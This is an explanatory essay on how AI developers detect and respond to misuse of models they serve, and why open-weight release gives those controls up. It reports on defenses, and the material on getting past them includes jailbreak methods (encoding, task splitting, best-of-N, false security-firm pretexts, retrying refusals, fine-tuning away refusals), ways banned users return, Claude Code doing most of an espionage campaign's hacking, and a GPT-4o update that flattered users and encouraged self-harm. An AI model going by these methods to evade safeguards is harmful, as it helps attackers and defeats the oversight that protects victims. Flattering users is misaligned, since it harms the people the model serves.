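# Why open-weight release removes detection and response as a defense against misuse

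## How AI companies detect and stop misuse of models they run themselves

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which then determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run or change the model, so every developer has to decide who gets a copy of the weights.

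The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of choices, from models that no outsider can use to models released together with their weights, training data and code. Two arrangements matter most for misuse. An API-served model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on computers its developer controls, and users reach it only through a service such as a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

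A developer that serves its own model can watch how people use it and step in when someone uses it to do harm. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see or recall the copies on other people's machines. This is the basis for the argument that open release removes detection and response as defenses and leaves only the safeguards trained into the weights. Judging that argument requires knowing what detection and response consist of when a company runs the model itself.

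Safeguards begin in training. After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, partly to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A prompt that gets past these refusals is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks put the request into Morse code or a language that was rare in the training data. Others split a harmful task into pieces that look innocent separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch.

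### Prevention, detection and response

Prevention stops a harmful request from succeeding, without anyone having to notice it first. Detection means noticing misuse, whether from logs, automated classifiers, odd account behavior or an outside tip. Response can begin only after the company has noticed misuse, and may include banning accounts, warning victims, repairing a safeguard or, in the extreme case, withdrawing the model.

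Developers can build prevention into a model's weights by choosing the training data carefully or training the model to refuse harmful requests. They can also run preventive measures on their own servers, outside the model. The most common of these is a classifier, a separate program that labels text as harmful or harmless and can block it.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer with a set of safeguards that they expect leading companies to use. Sorted by the definitions above, the set looks like this:

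| Safeguard | How it works | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline requests that would aid large-scale harm | Training-time prevention |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models check each request and each answer, block harmful ones and log the incident | Prevention when they block, detection when they log |
| Jailbreak bounty | The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys cheap ones on black markets | Detection |
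| Identity checks | Users prove who they are, so that a banned user has trouble opening a new account | Support for response |
| Suspensions, bans, reports to the authorities | Penalties rise as a user keeps making suspicious requests | Response |
| Vulnerability patching | The developer updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks | Response |

Some of these measures overlap. A patch is both a response to a known jailbreak and a way to prevent its future use, which is why companies describe the process as a cycle.

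### From a request to a repaired safeguard

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides its investigators' work into a cycle of six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. To run this cycle, the company must be able to see the traffic, link it to an identity, refuse service, and change the model it serves, including the filters around it.

The cycle starts when a request arrives from an account. The account holder is bound by an acceptable use policy, the part of the terms of service that lists forbidden uses. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman reviewed 30 developers' policies and found that they commonly forbid uses such as malware, fraud and harassment. The policies also allow the developer to punish violations, for example by limiting a user's queries or closing the account.

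A company can enforce such rules against someone only if it can link requests to an identity. That identity may be just an account with a history of requests, or it may be formally checked. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper, for example, uses login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. Sometimes the link points to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations.

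Next, software classifies the request. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each to detect a particular kind of harm. If one flags a possible attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer.

Detecting misuse often requires stored records of earlier requests, although blocking a single request does not. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each variation might pass for an oddly worded question, and the attack becomes visible only when someone looks at the requests together. For this reason, Anthropic decided that from June 2026 it would keep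 prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had previously provided for no retention.

Some of those customers objected, particularly in regulated industries, and the outcome shows that a company can monitor traffic in more than one way. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which the logs can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of the logs and send any flags to the customer's own staff for review. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, a phased rollout starts in autumn 2026. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a system in August that monitors for safety without retaining prompts and outputs. Under Anthropic's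 arrangement, the company gives up custody of the logs and its employees need not read them, but its software must still be able to analyze the traffic.

Software searches the stored traffic for patterns. In one technique, Anthropic summarizes each interaction and then analyzes all of an account's summaries together, which can expose an automated propaganda operation whose individual posts look harmless. The company also compares an account's activity with typical usage to find sudden spikes. Its analysts get some leads from outside the company by following hacker forums and social media and by comparing industry reports with their own records.

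A person then reviews the flag. Anthropic says that by default none of its personnel can read conversations in the retained data described above. A small group of approved reviewers can get access after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The investigators try to establish what the user was doing and how, and, where the evidence allows, who the user is.

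If the suspicion holds up, the company warns the user, suspends the account or bans it permanently, depending on the case. Much of this work is routine. Anthropic's *Platform Security* figures for July to December 2024 show 1.1 million banned accounts, about 36,000 appeals and about 1,500 reversals. Organized cases are far fewer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since it began public threat reporting in February 2024.

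Banning an account doesn't help people the user has already harmed, so the company may also warn victims and inform the authorities. It can do this only because the traffic shows whom the user was targeting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation. When they do, no single company sees the whole operation, so companies share findings with each other.

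Finally, the company repairs the safeguard that failed. It can retrain a classifier, change the model's instructions, or replace the model. Because everyone uses the copy on the company's servers, everyone gets the repair, whether or not they want it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involved a faulty model rather than a malicious user. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

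### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's own account of a case that went through the whole cycle of detection and response. It describes how a group that Anthropic labeled GTG-1002 used Claude Code, a tool in which Claude carries out programming tasks by itself, to break into computer networks. In a shorter announcement of the same title (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

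The operators targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a framework that gave Claude one technical job at a time, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and they claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Each job looked legitimate on its own, so Claude's refusal training did not stop the campaign. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion campaign, for instance to approve the move from reconnaissance to a break-in. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

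Anthropic eventually detected this activity in mid-September 2025 because it was sustained. The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. The investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

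The investigators could reconstruct the campaign in detail because Claude, running on Anthropic's service, had done most of the work. They could see which systems it had searched, what data it had sorted, and that it had sometimes invented credentials that did not work. They could not see what happened outside that service. Evidence suggested that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks, and banning the group from Claude would not remove that access.

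Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of actor it had investigated over the preceding months, from state services to lone individuals, had by then adopted the same method. The company handled those cases as it did fraud, surveillance and other kinds of misuse, through disruption, repair and, where appropriate, sharing.

### Why prevention does not have to be perfect

GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a crowd-sourced project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models. If prevention were the only defense, anyone who learned of a working jailbreak could keep using it until the model was retired. Detection and response limit how long a jailbreak works and how much any one user gets out of it.

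Clymer and colleagues turn this into a calculation, with time as the unit. Their hypothetical developer hires a red team, people who attack a system in order to test it, and measures how many hours they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Bans enter as extra hours, because a banned user has to find a way back in. The developer then combines two estimates. One is the chance p(t) that a novice who spends t hours on a harmful project succeeds. The other is the share w(t) of novices who would be willing to spend that long. In simplified form, the expected number of successes among N attempts is

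N × Σ w(t) · p(t),

summed over all values of t. Safeguards lower p(t), since part of the time now goes into evading them.

In a hypothetical case, a project might need 200 hours with an unrestricted model, and finding jailbreaks and replacement accounts might add another 150. Everyone who would give up between 200 and 350 hours now fails, even though every safeguard can still be beaten. The reasoning is about novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A state-sponsored group like GTG-1002 has far more patience and money.

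The developer's speed also matters, because prevention only has to keep the risk acceptable until the developer can fix a failure. In the same paper, the red team keeps looking for holes after release, and the developer estimates how high the risk could climb over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. A newly discovered jailbreak is tolerable as long as that worst case stays below the acceptable level and the developer can fix the problem within the month, for example by hardening a classifier or, if nothing else helps, restricting access to the model. The month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a given company needs.

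Detection and response work better against some harms than others. According to *Rapid Response* (2024), a study of how to block new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, the benefit of this approach depends on whether the developer finds a jailbreak before malicious actors can exploit it, how quickly it updates the system, and how much damage a single failure does. A fraud scheme that needs thousands of messages gives the company many chances to notice, and stopping it halfway spares the remaining targets. But if one answer supplied the missing step for a mass-casualty weapon, the user would still have that information even if the company banned them the next day.

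## Which controls are lost when the weights can be downloaded

Anthropic could act against GTG-1002 because the group's requests ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the same people had downloaded an equally capable model and run it on their own hardware, no developer would have seen the traffic. There would have been no accounts to close and no record of which organizations to warn. The argument about open-weight release extends this observation to developers and users in general. It has four premises:

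1. Detection and response need someone who stands between the user and the model.
2. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that place for good.
3. Nobody else takes the place to comparable effect.
4. Users can switch off any filter that the developer ships beside the model.

If all four hold, the only safeguards against misuse that remain after release are those inside the weights.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 depend mostly on how the software works. Premise 3 needs a different kind of evidence because it depends on how well other companies, especially those that host open-weight models for paying customers, detect and respond to misuse. Without premise 3, the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that the developer has lost these controls but someone else may have taken over some of them.

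### Why the developer's control ends

Weights need a separate program, the inference code, to load them into memory, feed in the user's text and compute the answer. A developer that serves its own model chooses that program and the computer it runs on, so it can check requests before they reach the model, store a record, or refuse to answer. Whoever downloads the weights makes those choices instead. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early evaluation of the risks, points out that anyone with the right technical background can write new inference code, or edit the existing code, to run the model without safety filters (premise 4).

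Premise 2 also rests on the fact that a downloaded model doesn't need to contact its developer to work. Any copy works as well as the original. A developer could ship inference code that reports back or shuts down on command, but a user who objected would run the weights with other code.

Premise 1 holds strictly for detecting misuse from traffic and for cutting a user off, because only someone positioned between the user and the model can see the requests themselves, tie them to an account and refuse the next one. It holds only loosely for noticing misuse in general. People who never see the traffic can still notice some misuse. For example, a victim may report a fraud, or an investigator may find a criminal advertising a tool on a hacker forum.

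In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists what developers of closed models can do about misuse: detect and disrupt it, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Once a developer releases the weights, AISI writes, "these options are lost permanently". Elsewhere on the same page, AISI says more cautiously that monitoring, classifiers and bans "cannot be universally applied" to public weights. This wording allows for a host applying them to the copies it runs.

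### Control by control

Some controls become impossible once a user has a private copy of the weights, while others keep working unless the user disables them.

| Control | After download | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Only if the user cooperates | Requests and answers stay on the user's machine. The user can keep records and share them, or keep none |
| Input and output classifiers | Only if the user cooperates | They are separate programs, and the user decides whether to run them |
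| Rate limits | Impossible | No server of the developer's counts the requests. The user's hardware sets the only limit |
| Identity checks | At the first download only | The developer can ask for a name before it hands over the files, but cannot check who gets a copy from the first recipient |
| Bans | Impossible | The copy works without an account, so the developer has nothing to close |
| Safeguard updates | Only if the user cooperates | The developer can publish a better version, but anyone may keep the old one |
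| Withdrawal | Impossible for existing copies | The developer can take down its own download page, which affects only people who have yet to download |
| Warning victims | Impossible from the developer's own records | The developer cannot see whom a user is targeting and has to wait for someone else to find out |
| Learning from incidents | Partly, from what others report | Users, researchers and victims may publish what they find, but the lessons protect only those who adopt a later version |

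Against deliberate misuse, a control that is possible "only if the user cooperates" is effectively impossible, because a malicious user has no reason to cooperate. Such a control can still help a bank or a school that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model, since that deployer wants working filters and would probably install an improved version. OpenAI wrote its guidance for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, with deployers like these in mind. In the model card, which describes the models and their risks, OpenAI notes that some developers and businesses will have to add safeguards to match the protections built into its API and products. It has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that, according to the technical report, classify content against a policy the deployer supplies.

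Meta took a similar approach with its Llama models. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, an article from late 2024, describes Llama's "safety layer" as an optional download that users must install by hand. Meta's researchers had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts in up to 26 percent of cases. They considered this acceptable partly because they expected deployers to add guardrails as good practice, which is reasonable to expect of a company with a reputation to protect but not of a criminal.

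Hardware costs partly replace rate limits when a model's weights can be downloaded. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it practical to use. It calculates that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally, even in compressed form, took at least eight high-end graphics processors costing about $200,000 in total. For DeepSeek's V3 the figure was about $256,000, before the cost of servers. These sums keep out many people, including most of the novices misuse safeguards are meant to stop, though renting the machines costs far less up front. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Cost is also a crude substitute for a rate limit because it screens users by their budget, regardless of what they are doing. Someone who owns the hardware can generate as much text as it will produce.

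When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it works. The testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. On a monitored service, investigators look for patterns like an account repeatedly resubmitting refused hacking requests. No investigator sees the requests made to a private copy, so its user can keep retrying indefinitely without being noticed.

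### What remains for the developer to do

Casper and colleagues at universities, companies, nonprofits and AISI give the most detailed account of how to manage the risks of open-weight models. They agree with premises 2 and 4 that users can trivially disable external safeguards, that copies spread irreversibly, and that nobody can monitor or moderate those copies centrally. They also describe two difficulties that the four premises leave out.

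Users can tamper with an open-weight model by fine-tuning it or otherwise altering its weights to remove refusals or add harmful abilities. Even safeguards trained into the model, which remain after release, are therefore open to attack. How long they last under tampering is a large, separate question.

The supply chain for an open-weight model often includes many parties in several countries, and each may modify the model before passing it on. This makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm. It also makes repairs harder, because when a developer corrects its original release, the versions that others derived from it remain uncorrected.

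Casper and colleagues then ask which technical safeguards are distinctive to open-weight models. To count, a safeguard has to apply to an open release and must not be trivial for the user to disable. Output filters fail this test. Five kinds of work pass it, and the paper sets out 16 open research problems among them:

- choosing training data so that the model never learns certain harmful abilities
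- training the model to resist tampering, or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge
- testing before release how dangerous the model becomes once someone tampers with it
- releasing in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use the model before publishing the weights
- tracing where models and their modified versions go, and what people do with them.

Only the first two create a lasting obstacle for a malicious user, and both work inside the weights, which is consistent with the argument. Testing and staged release help the developer decide whether to publish. The last item, tracing a model after release, is a form of detection that survives publication, but it can at best show that a modified version is circulating or that someone used it in an attack. It does not let anyone stop the person using it.

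### Two OpenAI models, and a recall in June 2026

OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model was faulty, not because of misuse, but the case shows how much a developer can do with a copy it controls. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was too eager to please. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so users had the faulty model for roughly four days.

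The tests before launch had mostly missed the fault. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery, and it launched the update. The company concluded that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtler problems. This is a problem for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix a fault for everyone after release.

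Casper and colleagues contrast this episode with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. Had OpenAI found a comparable fault in that model, it could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but it could not have changed the system prompt or restored an older model on other people's machines. OpenAI said in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

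A more drastic withdrawal followed a year later. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) identifies the order as an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Its identity checks were too weak to block only foreign nationals, because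 it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day (see also Fortune, 2026), within three weeks of withdrawing it.

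Anthropic thought the recall was unjustified because the technique had exposed a handful of software flaws that less capable models could find too. The recall also took away a product that customers who had done nothing wrong were using. People who run open-weight models cannot lose them this way, and AISI counts a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue among the benefits of open weights. For the same reason, no government or company can switch off a copy that a criminal holds.

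Two developers have tried to withdraw a model after its weights were public. One was Microsoft, whose researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. One of those uploads, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still available in July 2026 and showed 9,808 downloads in the preceding month.

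Google made a more limited attempt in November 2025, when it removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models, after Gemma produced a false claim about Senator Marsha Blackburn. Android Authority noted in *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) that developers could still reach Gemma through an API. Blackburn then complained, in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), that developers had already exported the weights and built them into hundreds of applications. The document is partisan and also accuses Google of bias against conservatives, but it is correct on this technical point. Removing Gemma from AI Studio did not affect the copies elsewhere.

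### Who controls the running copy

In all these cases, the outcome depended on whose computer ran the model. That usually matches whether people call the model open or closed, but in some arrangements it doesn't.

A thief who copies a closed model's weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open model. The developer can't monitor or recall the stolen copy, just as Microsoft couldn't recall WizardLM-2. Theft alone removes these controls for fewer people, because everyone else still uses the API, where detection and response continue, and a thief who wants to keep an advantage may not share the weights. If the thief posts them publicly, the model becomes open-weight as far as misuse is concerned.

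Some developers require people to fill in a form before downloading a model. This identity check may deter careless people and gives investigators a list of names, but the developer still can't monitor or block what people do with the model once they have it. One approved person can also pass the files on, and the WizardLM-2 episode shows how quickly people share files when they think a model might disappear.

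A license that forbids misuse also does not stop a copy that is already running. In 2024, after Reuters reported that the Chinese military had built tools on Llama, Meta replied that its acceptable use policy did not authorize this. The publication Transformer asked Meta how it enforced the policy and how often, got no reply, and could find no public case of enforcement. The threat of a lawsuit can still restrain a company that has lawyers and assets in a country whose courts will hear the case. But someone must first discover the breach, and the developer has no usage logs to check.

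Closed models can also run where their developer has no control over them. Since March 2025 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted the terms to allow all lawful uses, and when Anthropic refused, it designated the company a supply chain risk. One of its stated reasons was that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during military operations.

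In the lawsuits that followed, the parties had to establish what Anthropic could do to a model it had already delivered. Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no view of the deployed models and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In a parallel case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, states that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts. A monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene. The judge described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

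Nearly every row of the table above applies here, although Claude is a closed model. Only the customer's own monitoring remains. It might help the department catch an intruder or a rogue employee, but it doesn't protect Anthropic against misuse by the department itself.

Anthropic still has influence over the next version, and that point decided the other case. On September 25 the appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the department's exclusion of Claude under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court responded to the kill-switch point by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training in each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The two courts disagreed about the law, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible. A developer has considerable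 influence over a customer who will want a newer version, even though it can't control a copy running elsewhere. A developer that publishes weights keeps some of this influence, since many users will move to the next release, but it works poorly on a user whose current model is already good enough to do harm.

A developer that runs its model behind an API but keeps no logs cannot find patterns that appear only across many requests, reconstruct a campaign, or identify its victims. It can still run classifiers on each request as it arrives, limit request rates, ban users, and repair or withdraw the model. More important, it can change its logging policy, as Anthropic did with its 30-day retention rule, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot start logging what people do with copies they have downloaded.

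Fine-tuning services most clearly show the difference between safeguards inside the weights and safeguards that rely on detection and response. Several companies let customers train a closed model further on their own examples without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training used such services. A customer can therefore strip the refusals from a closed model. But the altered copy stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can still use detection and response, the only safeguards left. It can inspect the training examples, run its classifiers on the answers, and delete the copy if the customer turns out to be building something dangerous.

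## How much protection detection and response gives an API-served model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up detection and response, and how much protection it loses depends on how well they worked before. If every banned user returned the next morning, the loss would be small. A short calculation shows what bans and repairs can achieve in principle, but the threat reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2025 and 2026 give incomplete evidence of how well these measures work in practice.

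### A simple model of repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker keeps rewording a dangerous request until the model answers it. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. The company independently catches each attempt with probability q and bans the account at once. A successful attempt counts even if the company catches it, because the attacker has already read the answer.

An attempt leads to neither success nor a ban with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and then the attacker tries again. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives the probability that the attacker succeeds before losing the account:

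p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) = p / (p + q − pq)

The numbers below are only illustrative. They start from p = 2% and q = 10%, and the last row assumes a private copy of a model with the same refusals.

| Attacker's situation | p | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 2% | 17% |
| Five accounts, one after another | 2% | 60% |
| Twenty accounts, one after another | 2% | 98% |
| One account, after a repair | 0.5% | 5% |
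| Twenty accounts, after a repair | 0.5% | 62% |
| 200 unwatched attempts on a private copy | 2% | 98% |

With one account, the attacker is far less likely to succeed than the owner of a private copy. But an account lasts ten attempts on average, so twenty accounts allow about 200 attempts and give about the same chance of success as the private copy. How much a ban protects therefore depends on how much money, time and risk it takes to get another account. A lone amateur may give up after losing two accounts, but bans will hardly slow an organization that creates them by the thousand.

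A repair also works against people the company has never banned. If one detection leads to a repair that cuts p to 0.5 percent, the next attacker's chance of success with one account falls to about 5 percent, and with twenty accounts it falls from 98 to 62 percent. The owner of a private copy can ignore the repair, so their chance stays at 98 percent.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and bans are immediate, but in practice both assumptions often fail. If the attacker gets 50 more attempts between detection and the ban, the chance of success on one account rises from 17 to about 70 percent. Software that sends several requests per second, as in the espionage campaign of September 2025, can make 50 attempts in under a minute.

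Attempts also affect one another. A jailbreak that has worked once will probably work again, and its inventor may share it. If the company catches 10 percent of attempts, someone who starts with a jailbreak that works half the time still has about a 91 percent chance of succeeding before a ban, so detection at that rate hardly helps until the company repairs the safeguard.

Other dependencies help the company. Repeated variations of a prompt, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, form a pattern, so q tends to grow with the number of attempts. A replacement account may share a payment card or network address with the banned one. If such links doubled q to 20 percent for the last four of five accounts, the attacker's chance would fall from 60 to about 44 percent.

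### What the companies report

Real-world values for p and q are hard to find because the companies mostly publish counts of bans. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to distill ChatGPT's model, which means training another model on its answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions that Google disables malicious Gemini accounts but gives no totals. A large number of bans may reflect thorough enforcement or a lot of abuse.

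The case studies give a better idea of how fast attacks move. According to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ban the next day could protect only later victims.

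Companies also depend on outsiders to notice some operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud, among other schemes. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages suggest they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the mercenary company Wagner.

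Enforcement seems to work best against covert propaganda, because AI companies can see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it. Anthropic removed an account behind roughly 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages with little visible response from real readers. Anthropic attributes the weak response to early disruption, but the articles had already failed to find an audience before it removed the account, so the campaign might have had little effect anyway.

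OpenAI's cases raise the same doubt. The two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) drew almost no engagement, and the Russian one in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) appears to have reached small audiences. An operation can also continue after losing its accounts. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center that Russian operatives used to recruit people in Latin America. The recruits apparently did not know whom they were working for, and they, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the center published.

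Organized groups often come back after a ban. In October 2025, OpenAI described a likely Russian influence operation as a repeat offender. The most detailed example comes from Anthropic, whose biology classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

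Banned users can return even more easily if they have money. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from the campaign between May and July 2026. Distillation differs from fraud and hacking, but it tests bans in the same way, and bans alone did not stop this campaign.

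The strongest evidence for the companies' safeguards concerns classifiers that block answers. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to distill Claude Fable's hacking abilities. It gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model, whose safeguards its staff thought weaker. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher working on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged most of the help to be clerical.

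Blocking an answer is prevention, so neither case shows that bans work, but open release gives up these server-side classifiers too.

Anthropic also found only one case of misuse involving its Fable and Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards or the most restricted access. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable was on sale for about two of the nine months the report covers.

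### What the reports leave out

Anthropic (2025) called its measures against misuse "generally effective" while acknowledging that criminals continually look for ways around them. Outsiders can't check that judgment without knowing how much misuse went unnoticed, which even the companies can only estimate. The companies also seldom publish numbers they could know, such as the time from an account's first misuse to its ban or the share of banned users who return. For instance, OpenAI's description of the Cambodian scam network omits the number of accounts and the date the scammers started using ChatGPT.

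The choice of cases also skews the evidence. Anthropic reports its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Groups that keep returning after bans make better case studies than people who give up after one, so the reports may make bans look less effective than they are against ordinary users. The reports may also make detection look more effective than it is, since they include only cases that a company eventually found.

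A developer could measure some of this protection by testing its own safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose that red-team members keep their accounts during the main test, with the developer telling them each time it would have banned them. A separate team tries to get past the identity checks to estimate how many hours a ban adds to a misuser's work. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

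This would measure the cost of a new account, which largely determines the simple model's results. It would also show how often the company catches its own testers, which is a rough guide to q. Real attackers may behave differently from paid testers, but a published result like this would be more informative than another count of bans.

### Getting back in after a ban

Sceptics mainly object that a banned user can get another account. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a hacking group linked to China trying to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script reportedly handles the puzzles and text-message codes meant to stop automated sign-ups. Another group used a relay that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing one account might not interrupt its work.

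Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a shift toward malware that uses AI while it runs. In principle, the AI company could cripple such a program on every infected device by disabling one API key. But the operators of PROMPTSPY, malware that uses Gemini to work out how to operate a victim's Android phone, can remotely send it a new key, which lets it switch accounts.

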